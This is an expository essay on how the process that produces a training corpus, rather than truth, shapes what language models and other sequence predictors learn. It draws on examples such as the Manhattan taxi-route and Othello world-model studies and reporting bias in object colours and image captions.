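# How the process that generates a corpus, rather than truth, shapes what predictors learn

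## How a corpus is made and what a predictor learns from it

A language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Developers train it on a corpus, a large body of text. For the models behind commercial chatbots, the corpus includes much of the public web, along with books and computer code. At each point in the corpus, the model assigns its probabilities, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it would give the actual continuation a slightly higher probability.

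Training does not compare sentences with the facts. If the corpus contains "The ship sailed in May", training pushes the model towards "May", even if the ship sailed in June. What the model learns depends on the generating process, which is the chain of steps that leads from the world to the corpus. This process includes who writes, what they choose to mention, what they get wrong, what editors and filters remove, and how many copies survive. Many of these steps involve selection, which makes some statements more likely than others to enter the corpus. Selection can favour true statements, since people often have good reasons to write down the truth, but it can also favour surprising or well-written ones.

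The same account applies to programs that predict chess moves or a taxi's turns, so the wider term "predictor" is useful for any model that assigns probabilities to the next item in a sequence.

### Log loss and its minimum

A language model works on tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) uses the example "The food was", after which a model might spread its probability over "delicious", "expensive", "bland" and many other words. Suppose the next word is "bland" and the model gave it a probability of one in eight. The training penalty, called log loss or cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability, which is 3 bits in base 2. A probability of one half would give a penalty of 1 bit, and certainty would give a penalty of zero. The penalty grows without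 limit as the probability of the actual word approaches zero. The penalties for successive tokens add up, so the total loss on a text is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the whole text.

Now let p(x) be the probability that the generating process yields the continuation x, and q(x) the probability that the model gives it. The expected loss splits into two parts:

Σ p(x) log 1/q(x) = Σ p(x) log 1/p(x) + Σ p(x) log p(x)/q(x)

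The first sum on the right is the entropy of the corpus distribution, which measures how unpredictable the text is and does not depend on the model. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the corpus, which cannot be negative. Since log t ≤ t − 1 for natural logarithms, the negative of the divergence is at most Σ p(x)(q(x)/p(x) − 1) = Σ q(x) − Σ p(x) ≤ 0. The divergence is zero only when q = p, so the best possible predictor reproduces the corpus distribution, whatever that distribution is.

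Saunshi and colleagues state as a proposition that, for every context that can occur in the corpus, the unique minimiser of the expected loss is the "true" conditional distribution over next words. In *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), predictions likewise converge to the true conditional distribution, given enough data, an expressive enough model and proper optimisation. In both works, "true" means true to the process that produced the text. Suppose 70% of the passages that raise some question answer it correctly and 30% wrongly, and nothing earlier in the passages distinguishes the two groups. The minimiser then gives the right answer 70% probability and the wrong one 30%, matching their frequencies in the corpus without any preference for the correct answer.

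Real models fall short of the minimum. Saunshi and colleagues attribute this to limits on optimisation, data and what a network can express. They also show that a network which condenses each context into d numbers, with d smaller than the vocabulary, is guaranteed to match the corpus only in d weighted sums of the word probabilities, and may not match the probabilities of individual words. The proposition also doesn't cover contexts that never occur in the corpus. A model's predictions there depend on the network's design and the training algorithm, which could in principle favour truth or anything else.

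We also cannot tell from a model's loss alone how far it is above the minimum. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, call this gap "excess entropy" and note that it cannot be computed from the corpus alone, because that would require knowing how unpredictable human writing is. The target of training is much better understood than its by-products. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) treats the conditional distribution as what training estimates, but describes the reasons why training also produces internal representations useful for many other tasks as not fully understood.

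### The generating process as a formula

If the minimiser is the corpus distribution, the next thing to ask is where that distribution comes from. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, sketches an answer in three steps. A population supplies agents, each with beliefs and desires; each agent forms an intention to communicate something; the intention becomes an utterance. A language model is then a smoothed version of the distribution of utterances. Adding the world at one end and an editor at the other, and folding the agent's inner steps into a single term, gives

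p(x) ∝ k(x) · Σ P(w) P(a) P(x | a, w), summed over all w and a

Here w is a state of the world, a is a writer, and P(x | a, w) is the probability that the writer produces text x in that state. The factor k(x) is the probability that the text, once written, ends up in the corpus. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by the total makes the probabilities sum to one.

Truth affects the corpus only through P(x | a, w), which covers whether the writer noticed what happened, believed it, thought it worth mentioning and reported it honestly. If this term does not vary with w, no amount of text carries information about the world. The factor k(x) depends only on the text, so it can represent a filter that scores web pages by their wording. A fact-checker who compared the text with the world would need a factor k(x, w), and truth would then also affect which texts are kept.

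The formula simplifies a good deal. It treats the choice of writer as independent of the state of the world, although events affect who writes, as when a war creates war correspondents. Andreas notes that real corpora also contain text from automated programs and text with no communicative intention behind it. Copies are easy to include by letting k(x) exceed one for a text that appears many times. The formula leaves out the order in which a model is trained on the texts, because that order is part of training, not the distribution.

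### A diary of wet days

In a place where 10 days in 100 are wet, a diarist who finds rain worth noting records 80% of the wet days and 10% of the dry ones. Each entry truthfully reads "wet" or "dry". Over 100 days, that makes 8 wet entries and 9 dry ones, so 47% of the entries read "wet". An editor who finds the dry entries dull later drops half of them. That leaves 8 wet entries and, on average, 4.5 dry ones, which raises the share of "wet" to 64%.

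In the formula, P(w) is 0.1 for wet and 0.9 for dry, P(x | a, w) is 0.8 for a wet entry on a wet day and 0.1 for a dry entry on a dry day, and k(x) is 1 for wet entries and 0.5 for dry ones. The three factors multiply to 0.08 for wet and 0.045 for dry, so wet accounts for 64% of the sum.

A predictor has a lower log loss if it matches the diary's figure than if it matches the climate's. On the unedited diary, a predictor that gives "wet" a probability of 47% has a loss of just under 1 bit per entry, which is the minimum. A predictor that gives it 10%, the correct share of wet days, has a loss of 1.64 bits. Training would move the second predictor away from the correct figure for the weather, even though the corpus contains no false statements.

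Anyone who knows the recording rates can correct for them. Eight wet entries at a rate of 80% imply 10 wet days, and nine dry entries at 10% imply 90 dry ones. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting. But the rates can't be worked out from the entries alone, because a diarist who never misses a day, in a town where 47% of days are wet, would produce the same mix of entries.

### When selection does no harm

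Statisticians studying missing data worked out when this kind of problem can be ignored decades before today's large language models. *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) gave the weakest general conditions under which an analyst can ignore the process that causes data to go missing and still always draw correct inferences. The main condition is that the data are "missing at random". Despite its name, this condition allows gaps to depend on data the analyst has observed, but once those data are accounted for, the gaps must not also depend on the missing values.

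Carpenter and Smuk (2021), in *Missing data*, derive a condition under which complete records are enough to learn how an outcome y depends on a given part x. If the chance that a record is complete depends on x but, given x, not on y, then the distribution of y given x is the same among the complete records as in the whole population. The two distributions generally differ if the chance still depends on y once x is known.

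Carpenter and Smuk give the example of five studies on whether sharing a bed with a baby raises the risk of sudden infant death. The designers of three of the studies had decided not to collect data on the parents' alcohol and drug use, which removed about 60% of the records from the full analysis. Once the analysis accounted for which study each record came from, whether these data were missing was unrelated to whether the baby died, so Carpenter and Smuk expect the remaining records to give a valid but less precise answer.

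Suppose 8 of the 10 wet days fall among 50 winter days and 2 among 50 summer days. A second diarist writes every day in winter and every other day in summer, whatever the weather. The entries then contain 8 wet days out of 50 for winter and, on average, 1 out of 25 for summer. These rates, 16% and 4%, match the true rates for each season. Only the overall share of wet days differs, at 12% instead of 10%, because winter makes up more of the diary. The first diarist chose days by the weather itself, so that diary's seasonal rates are not guaranteed to be right.

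Even the first diary can preserve the odds ratio between seasons. The diarist was eight times as likely to record a rainy day as a dry one, which multiplies the odds of "wet" by eight, from 1:9 to 8:9, and the editor doubles them again, to 16:9. If the diarist's preference for rain is the same all year, the winter and summer odds rise by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change. More generally, selection on the outcome alone biases the constant in a logistic regression but not the other coefficients (Carpenter and Smuk). A predictor trained on such a diary with the seasons marked would learn that winter is wetter than summer, and the correct odds ratio, but would greatly overestimate how wet both seasons are.

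More data of the same kind does not help. *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) proves that, without outside data or further assumptions, an analyst can recover P(y | x) from selected data if and only if selection is independent of y given x. Where this condition fails, there are always two different worlds that produce identical selected data, as with the two towns above, so no number of entries can distinguish them. The paper also shows that an analyst can solve the problem by measuring, in the whole population, the things that drive selection, which a rain gauge would do for the towns.

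For a text predictor, x is the context and y is the continuation. If a developer kept or dropped documents based only on their first line, the distribution of what follows a given first line would stay the same. Filters that score whole documents can change that distribution, because the score depends on the words the model has to predict. Before any filter is applied, writers have already chosen what to mention, largely because of what happened.

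### Three readings of a model's probability

A trained model gives "wet" a probability of 47%. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, distinguish three things that people take such a number to mean, and argue that researchers often confuse them. The first is the frequency of a string, or how often writers continue a text this way. The second is the chance of the event that the string describes, and it is natural to read the 47% this way, as a degree of belief about rain. The third is the weight of a response to a question, where the aim is to be right and the best policy is to give the most likely answer every time.

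Their illustration is a biased coin that lands heads more often than tails. The share of "heads" in text about coin tosses reflects both the coin and the habits of people who write about coins. The chance of heads is a property of the coin. Someone who knows the bias and must guess an unseen toss should always guess heads. For the diary, the three readings differ as follows.

| Reading | Question | Original diary | Edited diary |
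|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of a string | What share of entries read "wet"? | 47% | 64% |
| Chance of an event | What share of days are wet? | 10% | 10% |
| Best answer | Was a day picked at random wet? | "No", every time | "No", every time |

A common remedy for noisy probabilities is to take the model's most probable output. With the edited diary, this makes the predictions worse, because the most probable output is "wet", which is wrong on 90 days out of 100.

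Wagner and Abend give the condition under which string frequencies equal event chances. The writer must have observed the outcome and must always report it faithfully. The diarist in the first example is honest but doesn't meet this condition, because she doesn't always report what happened. The gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them is called reporting bias. Deception and poor observation also break the equality.

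Wagner and Abend consider a case in which people disagree about the shape of the Earth, with 80% answering round, 10% flat and 10% unsure, roughly in line with a survey of American adults. A model that matched those frequencies would say the Earth is flat in about one conversation in ten, possibly with complete confidence. That would be correct behaviour if the model's purpose were to imitate a randomly chosen member of the public.

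What usually follows a given text can also differ from what is true in a particular case. Corielli (2026), in *Formalizing the Sufficiency Gap*, isolates this difference with a process that generates zeros and ones in one of two regimes: either the digits strictly alternate, or each digit is a fair coin toss. The text does not record the regime. After a run such as 010101, an ideal predictor that puts 80% on the alternating regime gives the next alternating digit a probability of 90% (80% plus half of the remaining 20%). If the digits are in fact coin tosses, the correct probability is 50%. Corielli calls the predictor overconfident, which is fair only from the standpoint of someone who knows the regime. Across all runs that look like this one, the alternating digit comes next 90% of the time.

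In Corielli's model, better training cannot close the gap because the missing information is not in the text. An outside check can, if it is reliable enough. The text puts 80% probability on the alternating regime, which is wrong. If a check that identifies the regime correctly 75% of the time points to the coin, the alternating regime is still more likely, at 57%. The check must be right more than 80% of the time to make the coin more likely, and the predictor must also have learned to treat the check as evidence.

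### Base models and post-training

The result about log loss applies most directly to a base model, which is trained only on the corpus and whose probabilities estimate string frequencies. The assistants that most people use have also gone through post-training, of which Wagner and Abend describe two common forms. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue to train with log loss on a much smaller set of instructions and helpful responses, so the model moves towards the distribution of a different, hand-picked corpus. In preference training, they maximise a reward, typically a score from a second model trained to predict which outputs people prefer. This objective alone would put all the probability on the single highest-scoring response, so developers add a penalty for moving too far from the base model. Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. In *How reinforcement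 learning after next-token prediction facilitates learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) attribute recent progress in reasoning mainly to next-token prediction followed by reinforcement learning.

Post-training therefore shifts a model from the first reading of its probabilities towards the third. In one of Wagner and Abend's examples, the probability of "are" after the words "The keys to the cabinet" should match how often it follows them in the corpus. If a user quotes those words and asks which word is most likely to come next, the probability of answering "are" should be close to 1, provided that "are" is the most common continuation. A gap between these two probabilities is not a defect. But post-training has its own generating process, and truth influences it only to the extent that the people or programs that write and score the responses check for it.

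### The objection from world models

One objection to treating predictors as mere mirrors of their corpus is that predicting text well requires a model of what the text is about. Arora and Goyal illustrate this with a sentence that the computer scientist Terry Winograd made famous: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Grammar allows "they" to refer to either group. To resolve it, a reader must already know that demonstrations can turn violent and that councilmen dislike violence. Asked who feared violence, a human reader is certain, while a model that gives the two groups equal probability incurs a loss of log 2, or 1 bit, all of it avoidable. Ordinary text seldom includes such a question, but the same misunderstanding would often worsen predictions of the words nearby. Arora and Goyal turn this into a theory by assuming, plausibly, that errors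 on well-chosen questions closely track the avoidable part of the loss.

The formula for the generating process makes the objection precise. The state of the world, w, is a latent variable. The text need not state it, but knowing it helps to predict the text. If a diarist mentions soaked sheets on the washing line, a predictor that links soaked sheets to rain will predict the diary's next line better than one that has only counted entries. The writer, a, is latent too, and a predictor can improve by inferring who is writing. Facts have an advantage over opinions because the same facts influence what very many writers say. A network may therefore need less capacity to store the facts once, and each writer's departures from them separately, than to store every writer's whole picture of the world.

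If all of that is right, a predictor could hold both the correct rate of 10% for wet days and the diarist's habits, and combine them to predict 47% for the next entry. Training on log loss would have taught it the truth about the weather, while still requiring it to output the frequency of the word. It could not learn that truth from the diary alone, as the two towns show, but it might from a corpus that also held weather-station tables and insurance claims. Experiments are needed to show how often training on real corpora achieves this, and which answer a predictor gives when the texts are skewed or divided. The best tests use corpora whose generating process researchers know or have set themselves, and the simplest of those corpora contain no false sequences.

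## Taxi routes in Manhattan, where every sequence is true

A taxi route is true if every turn in it follows a street that exists. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained language models on three corpora of routes through Manhattan, all true in this sense. The corpora differed in the rule for choosing which routes to include. The models trained on efficient routes learned a much poorer map than the model trained on aimless ones.

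### Three rules for choosing a route

The researchers represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, each running in one of eight compass directions. Each sequence in the corpus gives the starting intersection, the destination, and the directions taken, followed by an end marker. It omits the intersections along the way, so a model can learn how they connect only by working out where each series of turns leads.

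For the shortest-paths corpus, Vafa and colleagues took the start and end of each ride from New York's taxi records and computed the shortest route between them, which gave 2.9 million routes. For the noisy version, they added random, traffic-like delays to the streets and computed the best routes under 50 different sets of delays, which gave 31 million routes. The random-walks corpus, which did not use the taxi records, had 91 million routes. Each walk began at a random intersection and took a random street at every corner, and its destination was wherever it stopped.

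All three models did very well by the usual measures. Their most probable next turn was legal almost 100% of the time. For start and destination pairs that were not in training, they produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time, and the shortest-paths model found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

But legal turns are weak evidence that a model has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has 1,000 rows and continues until the board is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

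### Telling places apart

A better test uses longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are possible after both. If they lead to different places, some continuation is possible after only one of them.

The compression test checks whether a model treats two routes to the same place alike. The researchers generated two random routes of equal length to the same intersection, sampled 30 continuations from the model after one route, and checked whether the model also accepted them after the other. The model accepted a continuation if it gave every turn a probability above 1%, and the pair failed if the model rejected even one turn.

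The distinction test checks whether a model tells different places apart. It collects continuations that the model accepts after a route to one place but not after a route to another. Distinction precision is the share of these continuations that match a real difference between the two places. A model with a perfect map would score 1 on both tests.

| Route rule | Routes | Model parameters | Legal next turn | Distinction precision | Compression precision |
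|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 89 million | nearly 100% | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 1.5 billion | nearly 100% | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Random walks | 91 million | 1.5 billion | nearly 100% | 0.99 | 0.50 |

Changing the 1% cutoff affects the scores a good deal, but the random-walks model did best on both tests at all four cutoffs that Vafa and colleagues tried.

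In the detour test, each model generated a route from a start to a destination, and at every turn the researchers had a fixed chance of replacing its choice with a random legal turn. They made sure a path to the destination always remained. The table gives the share of routes that were valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
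| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

Routes in the shortest-paths corpus average about 38 turns, so at a detour rate of 1% per turn, roughly a third of rides should include a detour. About that share of rides failed, which suggests that one forced turn was usually enough to make the model fail. The random-walks model handled detours much better. Even when every forced turn was the legal turn with the lowest predicted probability, it completed 93% of rides at a detour rate of 50%, and 51% at a rate of 75%.

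### What efficient routes leave out

Imagine a corner with streets leading north, east and west, and a destination reached fastest by going north. Every ride in the shortest-paths corpus that passes this corner on the way there turns north. The ideal predictor therefore gives north a probability of 1 and west a probability of 0, the same as south, where there is no street. For this destination, nothing in the corpus distinguishes a street that drivers avoid from one that does not exist.

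Rides to other destinations show some of the missing streets. But a street that no route uses never appears, and a city without it would produce the same corpus. The missing-data condition fails because whether a turn enters the corpus depends on the turn itself, even when the taxi's position and destination are known. Random walkers don't favor some turns over others, so if a turn never appears in a large corpus of walks, there is very probably no street there.

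Every partial route in the shortest-paths corpus lies on the shortest path to its destination. A forced detour therefore puts the model in a context that never occurs in the corpus, where log loss does not directly constrain its predictions.

Vafa and colleagues generated the routes for the compression and distinction tests by random walks, but only one of the three models was trained on such routes. The tests also count a street only if the model gives it a probability above 1%, while an ideal predictor of shortest routes would give an inefficient street no probability at all. Some of the low scores therefore reflect accurate prediction of an efficient driver. This doesn't explain the failed detours, though, because a model with the right map could have found another way.

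### Inside the models

The random-walks model seemed to have a bad map too. The map that Vafa and colleagues drew from its generated routes had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. But *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined the same model's internal activations and found a highly faithful map.

The researchers averaged the model's activations over many visits to each intersection, then used the averages to identify the taxi's position in new rides. For 99.6% of intersections, this gave the right answer at least 90% of the time. They also edited the activations to place the taxi at a different intersection. For 94% of the intersections tested, the model then usually chose the move that led from the new position to the destination, so it was using the map.

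The model failed mostly because it lost track of the taxi's location. Its representations of thousands of intersections overlap, and when the signal for the right one is weak, the model can mistake it for another. This happened mainly when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination. Such moments made up 5.4% of the test rides but only 0.1% of the training routes, and they accounted for 57% of the illegal moves. The random-walks corpus had few such moments because random walkers seldom get far. Their start and destination were typically 9 moves apart, compared with 32 in the test.

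The compression score of 0.50 also understates the map's accuracy. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 94 pairs of routes that failed the test, and in every pair the activations gave the correct shared intersection after both routes. The errors came later, when the continuations reached the same unfamiliar conditions.

The models trained on efficient routes did much worse. The position reading met the 90% standard for only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-paths model and 17.1% in the noisy one. These figures exaggerate the gap, because the shortest-paths model does encode the taxi's position on ordinary rides. A probe, which is a classifier trained on the model's activations, found the position with 92% accuracy.

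A model trained on efficient routes learns which way to head but much less about the streets that drivers pass by. Beckmann and colleagues could recover the exact set of legal moves from a model's representation of an intersection for 18% of intersections in the shortest-paths model, 22% in the noisy one and 99% in the random-walks one. Yet all three models encoded the direction of the destination. When the researchers set this direction artificially, the taxi followed it with a typical error of 26, 23 and 18 degrees respectively.

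### Route rule or size?

The corpora and models also differed in size, so the route rule is not the only possible cause of these differences. But the scores are some evidence against size as the main cause. The noisy model had 17 times as many parameters as the shortest-paths model and a corpus 14 times as large, but its scores were almost the same. The random-walks model had the same number of parameters as the noisy model and a corpus less than three times as large, but its distinction precision was 0.99, compared with 0.37 for the noisy model. The noisy model also processed more text in total, because it went through its corpus five times and the random-walks model only once.

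Model size is the easier factor to rule out. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained an 88-million-parameter model on the random walks. It was about the size of the original shortest-paths model, and it completed 85% of rides when random detours replaced 75% of its turns.

The effect of the amount of text is harder to separate from that of the route rule, but Beckmann and colleagues trained another model of this size on random walks and tested it during training. After 1,500 updates it had processed about 98 million tokens, fewer than the 120 million in the shortest-paths corpus. By then its representations gave the exact set of legal moves for 87% of intersections, compared with 18% for the finished shortest-paths model. This is strong evidence that the choice of routes, rather than their number, determined how well the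 models learned the streets.

Navigation took much more training. At the same stage, the model completed only 4% of rides in a severe detour test and scored 0 for compression. That score had risen to only 0.08 after about 650 million tokens and reached 0.48 by the end of training, after about 20 billion. The random-walks model's larger corpus may therefore explain part of its advantage on Vafa and colleagues' tests. Its walks also started from points spread evenly across the city, while the other two corpora followed taxi demand. A cleaner experiment would train identical models on equal numbers of routes between the same kinds of places.

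### Expert and random games of Othello

The board game Othello is a similar case. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained one model on championship games and another on random legal games. Both corpora contain only legal moves, but experts avoid legal moves they think are bad.

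In Vafa and colleagues' tests, the championship model scored 0.00 for compression and 0.65 for distinction precision, while the random-games model scored 0.98 and 0.99. When random legal moves replaced 10% of each model's choices, the championship model completed 5% of games without an illegal move and the random-games model completed 97%.

Here the difference in size is even larger. The championship model trained on about 112,000 games and the random-games model on 20 million, nearly 180 times as many. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) compared the two kinds of game using datasets of equal size. With 20,000 games each, a GPT-2 model trained from scratch made illegal moves 17.7% of the time on championship games and 26.8% on random ones. The six other models they trained from scratch also did better on championship games. Random games gave the lower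 error rate only with the full corpora, at less than 0.1% against 5.6% for championship games.

Size therefore explains much of the gap in legal moves. Karvonen had suspected this in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), and found that a chess model trained on 16 million human games represented the board accurately. But Yuan and Søgaard tested each model on new games of the kind it had trained on, and expert games are probably easier to predict. They also measured whether the next move was legal, and a model can score well on that without representing the game well. The Othello result is therefore weaker evidence than the Manhattan result that selection itself made the models worse.

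Li and colleagues also removed from the random corpus every game that began with one particular move of the four possible openings. The rate of illegal moves rose only from 0.01% to 0.02%. This filter left the play after the other three openings unchanged, whereas an expert's preferences shape the corpus at every move.

### Changing the training objective

Ordinary training penalises a model only for its prediction of the next turn. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained models on the shortest-paths corpus to predict several turns ahead. In their own variant, they also trained the model's internal forecast of later steps to match its actual internal states at those steps.

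The best version on most measures looked eight turns ahead. It raised compression precision from 0.11 to 0.14 and the share of valid rides with 1% detours from 69% to 73%, but distinction precision fell from 0.36 to 0.29. Zhong and colleagues attribute the fall to a trade-off, because training that makes the representations of routes with a shared future more similar also blurs some real differences between places. Looking further ahead also cannot supply the missing streets, since the later turns of an efficient route are efficient too.

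Teoh and colleagues used the random walks instead and trained the model to predict its own next internal state. Compression rose from 0.65 to 0.71, and the share of valid rides with 75% random detours rose from 85% to 95%. Training to predict several turns ahead, without the internal states, also reached 95% on detours but did not raise compression, which was 0.64. Beckmann and colleagues ran the original benchmark code on Teoh and colleagues' released models and got lower compression scores, 0.52 with ordinary training and 0.56 with the new objective. In both sets of results, the new objective raised compression much less than using random walks instead of shortest paths did. Vafa and colleagues had already scored 0.50 with ordinary training on random walks, more than three times the best score Zhong and colleagues achieved with shortest paths.

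## Object colours and what writers leave unsaid

Just as efficient drivers leave slow streets out of a corpus of routes, writers leave facts out of a corpus of text, often because their readers already know them. The philosopher Paul Grice described this habit in 1975 as one of several rules that people follow in conversation. Under his maxim of quantity, speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. The result is reporting bias, in which people mention a man with one leg but seldom "a man with two legs", and are more likely to mention a pencil's colour when it is blue than when it is yellow.

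### Murders, spleens and plane crashes

*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) demonstrated the bias with phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appears 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. "Was late" is 15 times as common as "was on time". Mentions of somebody's eyes outnumber mentions of somebody's spleen by about 390 to 1.

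For crashes, official statistics give the real frequencies. The last column divides the mentions by the number of crashes.

| Vehicle | US crashes in 2006 | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The web text also covers other years and countries, so only the comparison between rows is very meaningful. Relative to how often they happen, plane crashes get about 18,000 times as many mentions as car crashes.

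Grice's maxim can't explain all of this. Gordon and Van Durme add that people also write about what interests them. A report on a forest fire will mention destroyed homes, even if their destruction was predictable, and skip the dead chipmunks. A scratch on someone's left arm may be rarer than a pregnancy, but hardly anyone writes about it. How often people mention something therefore depends on more than its rarity, and no single correction would turn word counts into real frequencies.

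### The colour of a banana

Colour is a convenient test because researchers can ask people what colour things usually are. In Google's collection of scanned books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". For *The World of an Octopus* (2021), Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of 11 colours. They averaged the ratings into a colour distribution for each object, then compared these distributions with phrase counts and language models' predictions. For 198 of the objects, such as carrots and spinach, one colour dominates. Reporting bias should affect these objects most, because writers can leave out a colour that readers will assume.

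The models were GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT, none with more than 1.5 billion parameters. Their colour distributions matched the skewed phrase counts more closely than they matched the human judgements. For single-colour objects, they named the typical colour no more often than one would by relying on the phrase counts.

A year later, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, ran the test on much larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. They asked each model to complete a sentence such as "It is known that most bananas have the color", either with no examples or after five worked examples. The table shows how often each model's top answer was right for single-colour objects.

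| Predictor | Parameters | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase counts from books | – | 44% | – |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 40% | – |
| RoBERTa | 335 million | 43% | – |
| PaLM, smallest | 8 billion | 35% | 53% |
| PaLM, largest | 540 billion | 53% | 81% |
| GPT-3, largest | 175 billion | 71% | 82% |

Liu and colleagues checked ten errors made by the largest PaLM model and found only one clear mistake, which involved a red picnic basket. The others came from ambiguous questions or how the dataset was built.

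Five examples raised the largest PaLM model's score by 28 points, but they can't have taught it the colours of 198 objects. Probably the model had already learned most of the colours from its corpus, and the examples made clear that the question was about typical ones. This fits the result on log loss. A good predictor should favour "green" before "banana" in a story and "yellow" after "most bananas are", because writers use the two phrases differently. Phrase counts that ignore the rest of the sentence miss this difference.

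Liu and colleagues offer similar explanations. The larger models may have learned how writers use words like "most", or they may have memorised longer passages that state the typical colour, which would involve much less generalisation. Liu and colleagues also counted phrases in books and Wikipedia rather than in the models' training data, though they doubt that this difference could account for scores above 80%.

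Both studies tested older models, and newer ones do well on finer questions about colour. In *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* (2026), GPT-4's ratings of how strongly colours are associated with concepts correlated well with people's. But GPT-4 learned from images as well as text, so this result is weaker evidence about what models can learn from text alone.

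People who have never seen colours also have to learn about them partly from what others say. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025), most blind participants in one earlier study named the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately but did not use colour when sorting them into groups. Another study found notable differences between blind and sighted people in how they grouped animals by colour. In *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*, Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) attribute these differences partly to the language that blind people hear. If they are right, blind people's beliefs about animal colours reflect both what sighted people say and what they leave out.

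### Image captions

A photograph of a banana shows its colour even if the caption doesn't mention it. Paik and colleagues found that CLIP, a model trained on images paired with captions, was less affected by reporting bias in colour than the text-only models they tested, but still showed some.

Images don't supply everything that captions omit. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, examined four things that people seldom mention in captions: where objects are relative to each other, how many there are, what is absent, and what happened before or after. They set colour aside because they consider it easier to learn. Black looks similar on shoes and on a horse, while "before a game" and "before an exam" have no such visual feature in common.

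The researchers searched a corpus of 2 billion web captions for the relevant words and checked samples by hand. They then tested open versions of CLIP trained on this corpus, along with commercial models from 2024 whose training data is secret. Humans scored 100% on every test.

| What the caption describes | Share of web captions | Open CLIP models | Best commercial model | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
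| Position | 0.1% | 26–31% | 99% | 25% |
| Absence ("not") | 0.1% | 12–13% | 65% | 25% |
| Before or after | 0.2% | 52–59% | 97% | 50% |
| Number | 1.7% | 43–64% | 92% | 11% |

For comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of the captions. The scores for absence are below chance because CLIP tends to ignore the word "not". Each question had four captions. Three used "not" about something visible in the picture and one used it about something absent, so a model that ignored "not" would choose one of the three wrong captions.

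Kamath and colleagues compared 32 open CLIP models that differed in size and amount of training. More computing power helped with counting, barely helped with absence, and did not help with position or time. Adding translated captions from other languages didn't help either, which suggests that English speakers are not the only ones who leave these things out. The commercial models' high scores show that newer models can learn these skills, but their training data is secret, so nobody outside the companies can say whether scale or better captions made the difference.

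An experiment gives more direct evidence about the cause. Different groups of caption writers described the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With the instructions used for COCO, a widely used caption dataset, 2 captions in 100 described an absence and 2 described something before or after the scene. When the instructions asked for both, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. COCO's instructions told writers not to describe the past or future, which explains some of the second increase but none of the first. People could easily describe absences but seldom did so unless asked.

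The evidence that better captions would fix the models is weaker. Kamath and colleagues lacked the resources to build a large corpus with their own instructions, so they fine-tuned an existing model on 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting. Its counting score rose from 50% to 54%. Fine-tuning on the same number of ordinary examples, 7% of which involved counting, raised the score to 51%.

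How people usually describe things can influence the colour word a model chooses, even when an image shows the colour plainly. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested models on pictures of objects, from cubes to sofas, each rendered in 957 colours. One model, Qwen2.5, used common colour names in 55% of its answers for plain colour chips and 90% for objects.

### Impossible events and unlikely ones

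Reporting bias should affect a model's estimates of what is likely more than its estimates of what is possible. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) tested five models on pairs of short sentences, one plausible and one not. A model passed if it gave the plausible sentence the higher probability. Human raters judged the same sentences.

| Implausible version | Plausible version | Models correct | Humans correct |
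|---|---|---|---|
| The laptop bought the teacher | The teacher bought the laptop | 93–98% | 100% |
| The actor won the battle | The actor won the award | 86–93% | 99% |
| The criminal is arresting the cop | The cop is arresting the criminal | 79–89% | 100% |
| The boy tutored the nanny | The nanny tutored the boy | 74–84% | 95% |

The models did best on the first kind of pair, where the implausible event is usually impossible. In the other three kinds, the implausible event is only unlikely.

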